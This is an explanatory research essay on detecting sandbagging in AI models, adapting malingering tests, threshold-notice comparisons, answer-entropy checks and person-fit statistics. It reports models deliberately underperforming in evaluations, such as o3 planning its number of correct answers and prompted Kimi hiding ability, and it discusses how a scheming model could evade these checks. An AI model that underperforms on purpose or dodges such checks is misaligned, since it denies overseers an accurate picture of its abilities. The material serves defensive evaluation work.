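Investigators in exams, sport and finance had to wait for a reform, a scandal or an audit to change the incentive. AI evaluators can change it themselves by editing the notice given to the model. If the model is deliberately scoring just below the threshold, its score should rise and fall with the threshold stated in the notice. Otherwise, its score should stay roughly the same.

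Here are invented scores for two models that can both answer 90% of the questions:

| Notice in the test materials | Honest model | Model that shades its score |
|---|---|---|
| No consequence | 90% | 90% |
| A score above 70% blocks deployment | 90% | 65% |
| A score above 50% blocks deployment | 90% | 45% |
| A score below 50% blocks deployment | 90% | 90% |

The last notice is a control because it mentions the same threshold and penalty. If merely reading about deployment distracts the model, its score should drop under that notice too.

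To compare two notices, the evaluator can give the model the same 100 questions under each, in separate runs with no shared memory, and count only the questions on which the result changed. Suppose the second model gets 24 questions right only under the 70% notice and 4 right only under the 50% notice. If the notices made no difference, a change would be equally likely in either direction. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, gives

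z = (24 − 4) / √(24 + 4) ≈ 3.8

An honest model would show a shift this lopsided in the suspected direction about once in 11,000 comparisons, by an exact calculation. The evaluator does not need to know the model's true ability, because the model's results under one notice are the baseline for its results under the other. One model and a hundred questions are enough for this test, whereas the bunching test needed nearly 190 models.

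OpenAI used a reversed notice in its later work on o3. In one version of the test, a score above the threshold would block deployment, and in the other, a score below it would. As capability training went on, o3 reasoned more about being evaluated, but only in the version with an incentive to score low. The comparison covers the model's reasoning rather than its scores, but it shows that the direction of the incentive mattered, not just the mention of deployment.

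*Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, 2026) tested Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, on ordinary data-analysis questions with and without a note saying that evaluators would treat high performance as a sign that the model could sabotage research. Kimi underperformed on 43% of questions with the note and on none without it. However, this was a model organism that the researchers had prompted to pursue a hidden goal. The result shows that comparing performance with and without the note can expose sandbagging, but not that Kimi would sandbag without the hidden-goal prompt.

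Other models barely responded to a stated threshold. Chaudhary (2026), in *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, tested three older models with two versions of a document, one stating that they would lose capabilities if they scored low and the other that they would lose them if they scored above 50%. On 600 arithmetic questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 99.8% with the first version and 99.7% with the second, and GPT-4o-mini scored 97.8% with both. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 98.2% to 93.8%. That drop is too large to be chance, but 93.8% is far above the 50% threshold, so Llama was not keeping its score below it.

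The wording of the warning made a great difference, so an evaluator who tries one plain warning and sees no effect has not ruled out sandbagging. When another AI model repeatedly rewrote the warning to make it more persuasive, GPT-4o-mini's arithmetic score dropped to 4%. The model underperformed, but its score was far below the stated threshold rather than carefully placed just short of it.

### When the model does not believe the notice

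A note changes the incentive only if the model believes it. Haroen and colleagues read Kimi's reasoning to check whether it did. In about 42% of runs with the note, Kimi believed the note's description of the test, and it sandbagged in nearly all of those. In about half of the runs, it doubted the note and nearly always answered honestly. The overall figure of 43% therefore mostly reflects how often Kimi believed the note.

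The researchers then trained Kimi on invented documents that presented the penalty as real. Its doubts almost disappeared, and it underperformed on 96% of questions with the note but still on none without it. An evaluator can use this method only with permission to train the model. The training can also damage a model's reasoning, which the researchers countered with an extra training step. They acknowledge that the training might change a model's inclinations as well as its beliefs.

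Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle more broadly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They use training documents to change what a model believes its grader rewards, then check whether its behaviour changes to match. Moving a stated threshold is a simple version of this experiment that needs access only to the prompt.

A capable model may also recognise the changing notices as a test for sandbagging. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert behaviour became more common when researchers removed thoughts about being evaluated from the models' written reasoning, and less common when they added such thoughts. A model that suspects it is being tested may therefore answer honestly under every notice. To make that less likely, an evaluator can put the notice where the model will find it while working,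 as in the chemistry test, and never show two versions in the same run.

If the score moves with the threshold, the evaluator has good evidence that the model can control its score and that the notice influenced it. The motive is less certain, because the model may be trying to avoid retraining or may have interpreted the notice as a hint about what its developers want. This distinction may not matter much at first for a deployment decision, since in both cases the original score understated what the model can do.

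There is still little evidence that models do this unprompted. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a summary of its tests on major models, lists strategic underperformance in a pre-release version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and low rates of sandbagging in GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Haroen and colleagues looked for a related behaviour, hiding a goal from overseers, in 13 open-weight models and found it in none of them, so they had to create it with prompts and training.

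### When the developer stops short

Changing the threshold mentioned to a model cannot reveal that its developer kept the score below the real threshold. Suppose a company must add costly safeguards if its model scores above 50% on a dangerous-capability test. Its staff try several prompts, get 48%, and decide that they have tried hard enough. The model answered every question as well as it could under those prompts, and would have done so whatever threshold they mentioned.

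Detecting bunching in such scores would require many comparable results from many developers, but only a few companies build the most capable models. The developer's own records are a better source. If staff kept trying new prompts after scores of 20% and 35% but stopped at 48%, or tried much harder on tests where a high score was good publicity, an auditor should ask why. New York ended a similar problem by moving the grading to other schools. Similarly, an outside evaluator could choose the prompts and decide when to stop testing.

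## Testing for answers that are wrong on purpose

Most of the methods described so far need an estimate of how well the test-taker could honestly have done. An investigator can sometimes do without one on multiple-choice questions, because guessing alone gets some answers right. With two options per question, guessing gets about half right, so a person who gets far fewer right must know many of the answers and be avoiding them.

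### Doing worse than a guesser

*Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect in Japan who answered "I do not know" even to single-digit sums. Tsuji, who was examining the suspect for the court, laid out two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. In more than ten trials with different coins, the suspect chose the wrong set every time.

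A person who could not add would be wrong ten times in a row with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The choice of coins also ruled out the mistaken belief that more coins always meant more money. Someone who believed that would have been right in some trials, because the larger set was sometimes worth more. The suspect had to add up the coins correctly to miss every question.

Psychologists have turned this idea into standard tests, traditionally called symptom validity tests. In its 2021 consensus statement on validity assessment, the American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology calls them performance validity tests and keeps the older name for checks on the symptoms people report. Clinicians need them because a low score on a memory test has several possible causes. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) lists real impairment, poor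 concentration, refusal to engage and deliberate underperformance.

One widely used example is the Test of Memory Malingering. As *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* explains, the examiner shows 50 line drawings, then presents each one beside a new drawing and asks which of the two the person saw before. A guesser averages 25 right, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 3.5. The exact chance of getting 17 or fewer right is

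P = Σ C(50, k) × 0.5⁵⁰, for k from 0 to 17

This comes to about 0.016, or one guesser in 60.

In practice, clinicians use a much higher cut-off, about 45, to flag suspected malingering (faking for gain), because the task is easier than fakers expect and people with real impairments can do well on it. Setting that cut-off requires studies of real patients, whereas the below-chance threshold requires only arithmetic. This suits AI evaluators, who have few comparable models to study.

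### Why fakers seldom score that low

Sherman, Slick and Iverson (2020), who wrote the most commonly used criteria for malingering, originally expected many malingerers to score below chance. Later research showed that the below-chance threshold misses many of them, perhaps most. It catches a larger share in laboratory experiments, where volunteers fake a problem on request. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that the threshold detects 40–60% of these fakers and correctly clears about 95% of honest people. Roughly 40% of volunteers choose wrong answers throughout, and another 45–50% mix right and wrong answers to look like guessers.

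Some simple algebra shows how much someone has to hold back before the test can work. Let K be the share of questions whose answers the person knows, d the share of those that the person deliberately misses, and c the chance of guessing right. The expected score is

K(1 − d) + (1 − K)c

This is lower than c only if d is greater than 1 − c, however much the person knows. To score below chance with two options, a faker must deliberately miss more than half of the answers they know. With four options they must miss more than three-quarters, and with ten, more than 90%.

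A model that knows 60% of the answers on a four-option test would score about 70% if it answered honestly and guessed the rest. If it deliberately missed 70% of the answers it knew, it would score 28%, still above the 25% expected from guessing. OpenAI's o3 planned to answer four out of ten chemistry questions correctly, which would also be above chance on a four-option test.

The test is more sensitive when guessing is more likely to succeed. Tsuji suggests offering three sets of coins, two correct and one wrong. A faker who misses just over a third of the answers they know then scores below chance. Someone evaluating an AI model could similarly write four-option questions with three acceptable answers. A guesser would average 7.5 out of 10 and would get four or fewer only 2% of the time, so a model aiming for 4 out of 10 would stand out. But such questions measure knowledge poorly, since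 a model that knows nothing would average 75%, and a model that worked out the guessing rate could aim for that score.

Fakers also score below chance more often when a task looks hard. *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests* (Greve, Binder and Bianchini, 2009) compared three tests given to 1,032 people with alleged brain injuries, toxic exposure or chronic pain. The sections that seemed harder produced more below-chance scores, and using several tests caught more people than using one. Orthey and colleagues describe a patient who had to recognise a five-digit number after a delay. The patient scored at chance after five seconds and below chance after ten or fifteen, although the longer delays added so little difficulty that a five-year-old did well at all three.

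The method can also detect hidden general knowledge, which benchmarks test more than memory for particular events. In *Successful use of the forced choice test for detecting concealment*, Ashkenazi, Goldzweig and colleagues (2024) asked 277 students to deny that they attended their own college. The test detected hidden knowledge of the college about as well as it does hidden memories of an event.

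### What a below-chance score proves

When someone does score below chance, the result is very hard to explain except as deliberate failure. Under Sherman and colleagues' criteria, a single score significantly below chance is sufficient evidence, whereas failing one ordinary validity test is not if the examiner has given several. They quote an earlier description of such a score as the "smoking gun of intent". *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* (2025) still calls a below-chance score the best determinant of malingering.

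Sherman and colleagues dropped their old category of "definite" malingering, which had required a below-chance score, partly because such a score proves deception but not the motive. People with factitious disorder also feign illness on purpose, but not for money or to escape punishment. A below-chance score from an AI model does not prove the motive either.

Scores can also fall below chance for innocent reasons. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, a study of hearing tests, notes that technical or procedural errors can cause this. If a fault in the marking software shifted a benchmark's answer key by one letter, a model that answered every question correctly would score close to zero. Misleading questions can also lower a score below chance, because a model that falls for a tempting wrong option picks the right one less often than it would by guessing. An evaluator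 should therefore read a sample of the missed questions before concluding that the model knew the answers.

### Catching people who mix right and wrong answers

A suspect in another of Tsuji's cases started giving some correct answers partway through the coin test, but still got only 5 of 22 right. Someone guessing would score that low less than 1% of the time. More careful fakers keep their score close to what guessing would produce, so investigators then have to look at the order of the answers.

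Orthey and colleagues asked 73 volunteers to fake red-green colour blindness, and analysed only those who said they had tried to mix right and wrong answers. In the basic version, volunteers saw a red and a green square 100 times and had to choose the green one each time. The total score barely distinguished the fakers from simulated colour-blind people. If you picked one of each at random, the faker's total would look more suspicious 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

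Counting how often the answers switched between right and wrong raised that figure to 69%. People who try to be random switch too often, about 60% of the time instead of 50%. Over 100 answers, that difference is only about two standard deviations, so the method needs long tests.

In another version, some squares were fainter than others, which makes no difference to someone who truly cannot tell the colours apart. Faintness had a statistically significant effect on the answers of about 28% of the fakers, compared with 5% of the simulated people.

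A count of switches will often fail on AI models, because many evaluators put each question in a new conversation, where the model cannot see its earlier answers and so has no sequence to balance. If it can see them, or is told its running total, a different pattern may appear. In one prompt, Haroen and colleagues told Kimi K2.6 that it was on item 15 of 20 and had already reached its ceiling of ten accepted answers. A model that kept to such a ceiling throughout a test might give ten right answers followed by ten wrong ones. If the order were random, all ten right answers would come first only about once in 185,000 tests. The evaluator would need to shuffle the questions before the test, because the later ones might otherwise be harder.

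### Three small models told to underperform

In April 2026 an independent researcher, Jon-Paul Cacioli, tested whether below-chance scores can reveal that a language model is giving wrong answers on purpose. Cacioli registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting any data, and reported the experiment in *Below-Chance Blindness*. It tested three small models: Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. It used 500 questions each in physics, law, psychology and economics from MMLU-Pro, a graduate-level benchmark with ten options per question.

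Every model answered every question under four conditions, which made 24,000 answers in all:

- an ordinary request to answer
- an instruction to "deliberately underperform" and act like a much weaker model
- one of three other instructions: answer like a struggling student, disagree with the consensus, or choose the least likely answer
- a warning that the test was high-stakes, with no request to do badly

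Guessing would get about 10% of the questions right. Because there were 12 combinations of model and subject, Cacioli set a strict threshold for calling any one of them below chance, equivalent to about 29 or fewer correct answers out of 500. The method would look promising only if at least three of the 12 scored that low.

No model told to underperform scored below chance, which is 10% on questions with ten options. The lowest score was 15.6%, by Llama on law. Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction. In psychology, for example, Qwen's score went from 63.2% to 61.6%. Llama did respond, and its economics score fell from 49.2% to 30.0%. But depending on the subject, it missed only 35–70% of the questions it had previously got right, and it would have had to miss more than 90% of them to fall below chance.

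Asking for the least likely answer had a very different effect. Qwen scored 2.4% in economics and 3.0% in physics, and Phi scored 3.0% in both psychology and economics. Each figure comes from only about 167 questions, but a guesser would score 3% or less about once in 1,900 tests of that length. The two models' other four scores ranged from 5.4% to 12% and are harder to distinguish from guessing. Llama never scored below 10%.

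Qwen and Phi could therefore recognise and avoid right answers, at least in some subjects, but they did not do so when instructed to underperform. The experiment is consistent with the logic of the below-chance test, but the test would have detected none of the models that were asked to sandbag.

### Answers crowded onto a few letters

Llama lowered its score in a cruder way. When told to underperform, it answered E 31.8% of the time and F 26.1% of the time, whatever the question. On physics questions where E was correct, it scored 32.7 percentage points higher under that instruction than when it was trying to answer correctly.

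The benchmark might simply have had unusually tempting wrong answers at E and F. Cacioli (2026) tested this in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* by asking the same 2,000 questions again with the options rotated. All ten options moved by the same number of places, so an answer at B might move to G. A model choosing by content should follow the answer to its new letter.

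Cacioli measured the crowding with normalised entropy. If pᵢ is the share of answers given to letter i, then

normalised entropy = −(Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / ln 10

The result is 1 if the model uses all ten letters equally and 0 if it always gives the same letter. If half the answers are E and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine letters, the result is 0.78.

Llama's entropy fell from 0.972 when it answered honestly to 0.681 when it was told to underperform, and its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%. Rotating the options barely changed which letters it used. E made up 51.2% of its answers before the rotation and 49.9% after. With the options rotated, Llama got 72.1% of the questions right when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. Qwen and Phi again did little to underperform, and their entropy stayed above 0.97.

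The result for individual questions was less clear. Cacioli had planned to conclude that Llama was choosing by position only if, among other conditions, it gave the same letter before and after rotation on more than half the questions. Llama gave the same letter on 37.3% and followed the content to its new letter on 19.7%. On most of the others, it chose a different letter near E. The content evidently still had some influence, even though Llama's overall preference for certain letters hardly changed.

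This check needs much less data than a search for below-chance scores. In the first study, E's share of Llama's answers rose from about 11% to 32%. On 100 questions, that increase would be nearly seven standard deviations. The evaluator needs only the letters the model chose and, for comparison, how often it normally chooses each letter.

However, the check works only if the model favors certain letters. A model that knows the right answers and picks wrong ones by their content can spread its choices over all the letters, which keeps its entropy close to 1. If it also misses only some of the questions it knows, neither entropy nor a below-chance test will reveal the deliberate errors.

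### More precise instructions

Cacioli (2026), in *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, examined whether clearer instructions would make a model choose wrong answers by content. Llama-3-8B and the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B answered the same 2,000 questions honestly and under six instructions to do badly. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| Instruction | Correct answers | Normalised entropy | Share on the commonest letter |
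|---|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 38.4% | 0.971 | 14.4% |
| Vague adversarial instruction | 29.9% | 0.922 | 23.2% |
| Deliberately underperform | 21.7% | 0.696 | 49.6% |
| Imitate a less capable model | 14.2% | 0.530 | 53.3% |
| Invert the answer | 13.5% | 0.859 | 32.7% |
| Find the likeliest answer, then avoid it | 9.9% | 0.006 | 99.9% |
| Choose the least likely answer | 16.9% | 0.803 | 35.5% |

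The two-step instruction to find the likeliest answer and then avoid it describes what a human malingerer does, but it had the opposite of the intended effect. Llama-3-8B chose option I on 99.9% of the questions and Llama-3.1-8B on 87.4%. Both models also always chose I when the prompt contained formatting instructions but no question. Llama-3-8B's accuracy of 9.9% is therefore roughly the share of questions whose right answer was I, and would look like honest ignorance if accuracy were the only measure.

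A small model may be unable to carry out both steps at once. Cacioli also considers other explanations, including side effects of the compression used to run the models on a single graphics card. Only one instruction had two steps, so the experiment cannot show that the number of steps caused the collapse.

A model could crowd its answers onto one letter and still take the questions into account. When told to underperform or to imitate a weaker model, both Llamas heavily favoured one letter, but they were still more likely to get a question right if they had answered it correctly under honest instructions.

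Cacioli's screen flags a model if its entropy is below 0.90 and more than 40% of its answers are the same letter. It would flag Llama-3-8B under three of the six instructions. It would miss the instruction to invert the answer, which cut accuracy from 38.4% to 13.5% but left the letters fairly well spread.

The false-positive rate is unknown. The screen flagged nothing when the models saw real options but had to pick any one of them or answer a nonsense question. This is encouraging, but it amounts to only four checks. Other stressful or confusing prompts might cause crowding without any intention to underperform. A software fault that dropped the question text might also cause it, since the models gave the same letter every time when they had no question to read.

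### Whether the results apply to larger models

All of these models were small and came out in 2024, and only the Llamas followed the instruction to underperform, which was always explicit. In the first study the models had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning. In the main experiments they always gave their most probable answer, with no random variation.

Training a model to sandbag may not produce below-chance scores either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model organism based on Google's Gemma-2, which answered multiple-choice questions competently when the prompt contained a secret trigger. Without the trigger, its accuracy was close to random, so the below-chance test would not distinguish it from a model that didn't know the answers.

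There is little direct evidence for frontier models. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) applied validity scales from clinical personality tests to 20 of them, using 524 questions, but it examined their confidence rather than deliberate errors. For instance, it checked whether a model stayed confident in its wrong answers or withdrew its right ones. It classed four models' responses as invalid. Haroen and colleagues studied deliberate errors, but they counted a wrong answer as sandbagged only if a second model judged from the full transcript that Kimi had submitted it on purpose. That method depends on Kimi writing down its intention.

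Larger models can probably do what the small Llamas could not, judging by o3's chemistry test and GPT-5's questionnaire answers. A model with that much control doesn't need to choose the same letter for most of its answers. It could still score below chance if it missed too many questions, but it could avoid this by choosing its number of wrong answers in advance, as o3 did. Cacioli also expects the entropy check to become less useful as models become more sophisticated.

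An evaluator can still run both checks on any multiple-choice benchmark with almost no effort, and should investigate if either result is suspicious. A frontier model that passes both may still have underperformed, so the next step is to examine which questions it missed.

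## Testing whether right and wrong answers fit the ability level

A test-taker of average ability should get most easy questions right and most hard ones wrong. The reverse is suspicious, even if the total score is ordinary. Person-fit statistics measure how improbable a test-taker's pattern of right and wrong answers is, given their estimated ability. Exam investigators mostly use them to look for leaks and copying, which produce unexpected right answers, but deliberate mistakes can also produce an unusual pattern.

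### The l_z statistic

One of the most popular person-fit statistics, l_z, dates from 1985. Item response theory gives the chance P that someone of ability θ will answer an item correctly. Multiplying P for every item the person passed by 1 − P for every item they missed gives the likelihood of the whole pattern, and l is its natural logarithm. Then

l_z = (l − expected value of l) / (standard deviation of l)

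The expected value and standard deviation are those for honest test-takers of the same ability. A strongly negative l_z means the pattern of answers is much less likely than is usual for them.

Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, gives an equivalent form that is easier to calculate:

l_z = Σ (X − P)w / √(Σ w²P(1 − P)), where w = ln(P / (1 − P))

X is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The weight w is positive for items the person will probably get right and negative for items they will probably get wrong.

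Here are five items with a discrimination of a = 1, for a candidate of ability θ = 0:

| Difficulty | Chance of passing (P) | Weight (w) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | +2 |
| −1 | 0.73 | +1 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −2 |

The weights of the items that an honest candidate passes add up to 1.99 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.11. If a candidate scores three out of five by passing the three easiest items, the weights add up to 3, and l_z is (3 − 1.99)/1.11, or about +0.9. If a candidate gets the same score by passing the three hardest, the weights add up to −3, and l_z is about −4.5.

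On a long test, l_z roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so the common cut-off of −1.65, cited by He and colleagues, should flag about 5% of honest test-takers. Five items are far too few for this approximation. On a test that short, the approximation implies that about one honest test-taker in 300,000 would have an l_z of −4.5 or lower, but the exact figure is one in 1,000.

A simpler statistic counts Guttman errors, which are pairs of items where the candidate missed the easier one and passed the harder one. On a five-item test, a candidate who passes only the three easiest items has no Guttman errors, and one who passes only the three hardest has six, the most possible with three passes. The count requires only a ranking of the items by difficulty.

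How well these statistics work depends heavily on the test. He et al. report simulations in which l_z caught from 35% to 98% of abnormal patterns at a 5% false-positive rate. In other simulations, several person-fit statistics caught an average of 37% on a 30-item test and 51% on a 60-item test. Detection improves when the items sharply distinguish stronger from weaker test-takers and cover a wide range of difficulty.

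### Estimating ability from suspect answers

In the example, θ was known, but an investigator usually has to estimate it from the suspect answers. The estimate is normally the ability that best explains those answers, so they look less surprising than they would at the person's true ability. As a result, l_z varies less among honest test-takers than it would under the normal distribution, and the usual cut-off flags fewer honest people than intended but also misses more cheats.

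Tom Snijders published a correction in 2001, and Sinharay derives a simpler version of it. The investigator subtracts the following from the variance of the weighted sum:

Var(θ̂) × (Σ P′w)²

Here θ̂ is the estimated ability, Var(θ̂) is the uncertainty in that estimate, and P′ is how fast the chance of passing rises with ability.

Suppose a test has 50 items with a = 1 and difficulties spread evenly from −2 to 2. For a candidate at θ = 0, the positive and negative weights cancel, so the correction is zero. At θ = 2, nearly all the weights are positive, and the corrected variance is about 37% of the original. Without the correction, the −1.65 cut-off would flag about 3 in 1,000 honest candidates of that ability instead of the intended 50. AI evaluators should therefore use the correction when a strong model takes a fairly easy test.

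The correction makes the false-positive rate more accurate, but it cannot recover the true ability of a test-taker who answers dishonestly. Suppose a model could pass all 50 items but deliberately misses 20, which lowers its estimated ability to about 0.5. If it picks the 20 at random, its corrected l_z is about −4.5, because it misses far more easy items than expected at that ability.

If the model instead misses exactly the 20 hardest items, l_z is about +3.4. That pattern is too regular, since an honest test-taker would miss a few easy items and pass a few hard ones. Investigators can also flag values above +2, as He and colleagues note. To avoid a flag in either direction, the model would have to miss easy items occasionally and hard items often, as a genuinely weaker model does.

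Faking a lower ability level convincingly requires a good sense of which items are hard. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 20 models, including GPT-5, were poor at judging this. Their difficulty estimates hardly distinguished the questions they would get right from those they would get wrong. When told to answer like weak students, they often still solved questions that such students would miss. But models do not always need to judge difficulty well to escape detection. In the exercise described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, sandbagging models evaded black-box tests by imitating weaker models.

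Cacioli's experiments with two small Llama models give some idea of how deliberate errors are spread across easy and hard questions. Cacioli counted a question as hard for a model if the model got it wrong when answering honestly, then correlated difficulty with success under each instruction to do badly. A strongly negative correlation means that the model still got most of the easy questions right.

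Under a vague adversarial instruction, the correlation was −0.57 for one model and −0.58 for the other. It weakened to about −0.37 for both when they were told to underperform deliberately, and to −0.18 and −0.29 when told to imitate a less capable model. The models were therefore missing many questions they could answer, the kind of error that lowers l_z. However, Cacioli had the models' honest answers for comparison. An evaluator without them would have to estimate question difficulty from other models' answers, and the signal would probably be weaker.

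### Excessive caution on a safety benchmark

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested person-fit in a study of 192 AI models and eight safety benchmarks. Five of the benchmarks check whether a model refuses harmful requests. The other three cover refusals of harmless requests, harm that depends on context, and truthfulness.

In this study, a "correct" answer is usually a refusal, and "ability" mostly means strictness. Three underlying factors explained 77% of the variation between models, so the eight benchmarks do not measure a single ability. Models that were strict about harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A model can therefore have an uneven record across the benchmarks without any tampering, so the study calculated l_z within one benchmark, using 196 harmful requests from HarmBench.

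The researchers then changed some models' behaviour by telling them, in a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation), that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction had three versions: a plain one, one that gave the model a persona, and one that offered an incentive. It applied to every request (uniform), only to the category of harm where the model was weakest (targeted), or only when a certain phrase appeared (triggered). They call this sandbagging, although the added caution made the models look safer and did not hide a skill.

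The cut-off was an l_z of −0.87, which flags the worst-fitting 10% of models without the instruction. Under a standard normal distribution, it would have been −1.28. The difference may come partly from estimating ability from the same answers, and it shows why basing the cut-off on real models is safer than basing it on the theoretical distribution.

| Where the instruction applied | Runs that person-fit flagged | Typical change in estimated ability |
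|---|---|---|
| Weakest category only | 28 of 31 (90%) | +0.24 to +0.35 for both selective types |
| When a phrase appeared | 29 of 30 (97%) | +0.24 to +0.35 for both selective types |
| Every request | 11 of 31 (35%) | +1.69 |

Selective caution is easy to detect because the model refuses some requests it would normally accept while its other answers stay the same. Uniform caution makes the model look stricter overall, which is not suspicious in itself. Person-fit flagged 11 uniform runs, 7 of which used the incentive version. It flagged only 4 of the 21 runs (19%) that used the other two versions, not far above the 10% of ordinary models it flags by mistake.

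Comparing the model with its own past results worked much better for detecting uniform caution. The researchers estimated ability again from a 40-item test and flagged any change larger than the smallest that such a test can reliably detect. This ability-shift test caught 84% of the uniform runs. The two tests together caught 94–97% of runs, wherever the instruction applied. Using both also gives an ordinary model two chances to be flagged, so the combined false-positive rate must be at least 10%.

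These are good results for a black-box method that needs few resources, but each rests on only about 30 runs. They also concern refusals, which a model can give in the same few words for almost any request. To hide a skill, a model has to decide which questions to miss and give plausible wrong answers. The models were following a prompt, and nobody had trained them to evade the tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that a scheming model could vary its answers more cleverly and be harder to catch.

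The ability-shift test also needs an earlier result that the evaluator trusts. If a model has underperformed since its first evaluation, its ability will not appear to change. An evaluator can instead compare two groups of items within one test. Sinharay notes that such specific tests can be more powerful than l_z when the investigator knows what kind of cheating to look for. A rough version is

z = (θ₁ − θ₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

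where θ₁ and θ₂ are the abilities estimated from each group of items, and SE₁ and SE₂ are their standard errors.

Suppose a model's estimated ability is 1.5 on 40 ordinary biology questions and 0 on 40 questions about dangerous pathogens, with standard errors of 0.41 and 0.36. Then z is about 2.7. Among models equally good at both, only one in 300 would have a z that high by chance. But the model may really know less about pathogens, perhaps because its developer removed that material from the training data.

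### Questions that are hard for people but easy for AI

If an evaluator gave a model a human exam and took the difficulty of each question from past candidates' results, the test would produce false signs of cheating, although the evaluator would not need to test many models.

*Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses* (Strugatski and Alexandron, 2025) compared three chatbots with students on a chemistry test and a university entrance exam, with the aim of catching students who use chatbots to cheat. Each chatbot took each exam 20 times. On both exams and all four person-fit statistics, every chatbot's answers fitted the human pattern significantly worse than the students' answers did. The significance is probably overstated, because a chatbot's 20 runs are less independent than 20 students' papers, but the result was very consistent.

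The chatbots had difficulty with different questions than the students did, and they also differed from one another. When their answers made up 25% of the data, most of the differences from the students were no longer significant. This happened without any attempt at concealment, because the chatbots' answers now helped define what was normal.

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, looked at which questions caused the mismatch. Exam boards use differential item functioning to find questions that are unfair to a particular group. The method checks whether people in two groups have different chances of passing a question even when they do equally well on the rest of the test. The version that worked best here fits the equation

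ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃RG

R is the score on all the other questions, and G is 0 for a student and 1 for a chatbot. If β₂ is not zero, the question favours one group. If β₃ is not zero, the size or direction of the advantage depends on ability.

To check for false alarms, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random groups of students 50 times. The method never flagged a question on the entrance exam. On the chemistry test, it repeatedly flagged a few, all of which were poor at separating strong students from weak ones.

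The students and the six chatbots had similar averages on the chemistry test, 71% and 76%, but very different results on some questions:

| What the question required | Students | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting a diagram of particles in a solution | 92% | 48% |
| Working out a mass from a gas volume in several steps | 83% | 46% |
| Seeing what "measured under the same conditions" implies | 78% | 37% |
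| Tracking concentration through a series of solutions | 43% | 92% |
| Applying conservation of mass to a whole experiment | 48% | 98% |
| Assigning oxidation states | 37% | 80% |

Across all 22 questions, the students' and chatbots' success rates have a rank correlation of only about 0.04, so the students' results barely predict which questions the chatbots get wrong. A chatbot that misread the diagram but solved the concentration problem would make a Guttman error by the students' order of difficulty. Zeinfeld and colleagues note that some of the newer models' success may also come from having seen the questions in training.

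The mismatch is sometimes smaller. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with about 10,000 human solvers per puzzle on the New York Times Spelling Bee and found correlations of 0.28 to 0.42 between human difficulty and the models' miss rates. Li and colleagues asked models to predict how hard medical licensing, English reading and American college entrance questions were for people, and the average correlation with real difficulty was only 0.28. Difficulties calculated from the models' own right and wrong answers matched human difficulty even less closely.

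A person-fit test should therefore use item difficulties estimated from other AI models' answers, as the safety study did. This leaves the evaluator with a small number of models and the risk that many of them have seen the same leaked items.

### Wrong answer keys and uneven skills

Even with difficulties taken from AI models, an honest model can fit badly because the benchmark itself is wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for mislabelled items, where the answer key is wrong, using the results of 114 models on seven benchmarks. They used a four-parameter model:

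P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The new parameter d is the chance that an extremely able model's answer is marked correct. For a sound item, d should be close to 1. If the answer key is wrong, the strongest models give the right answer and are marked wrong, so success falls as ability rises. Land and Bikel fitted each item once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, then ranked the items by how much better d = 0 explained the results. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled, according to reference labels from GPT-5.4.

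A strong model that is marked wrong on mislabelled items may get a person-fit score that suggests it is failing on purpose. An evaluator should therefore remove these items before calculating l_z, but keep them to check for memorisation. A model that agrees with many wrong keys may have memorised them, just as shared mistakes suggest copying in an exam. Skywork-Reward V2, a model that developers use to score other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the detected mislabels on one group of benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel say that this could come from contamination or from tuning the model too closely to those benchmarks, and that the answers alone cannot show which.

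Models can also be genuinely better at some subjects than others. When Land and Bikel estimated each model's ability separately for each part of the benchmarks, the scoring models did better than their average at judging which response people would prefer and worse on factual questions. The differences were typically 0.2 to 0.5 on the ability scale, about as large as the shifts that selective caution caused in the safety study. An evaluator who sees a gap of that size in one subject should check whether similar models have it too.

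### Performance that changes during a test

Shuffling the items does not change l_z, so it cannot show that a model started well and then held back. He and colleagues describe cumulative-sum statistics that can. One of them starts at zero and is updated after each of the n items:

Cᵢ = min(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + (Xᵢ − Pᵢ) / n)

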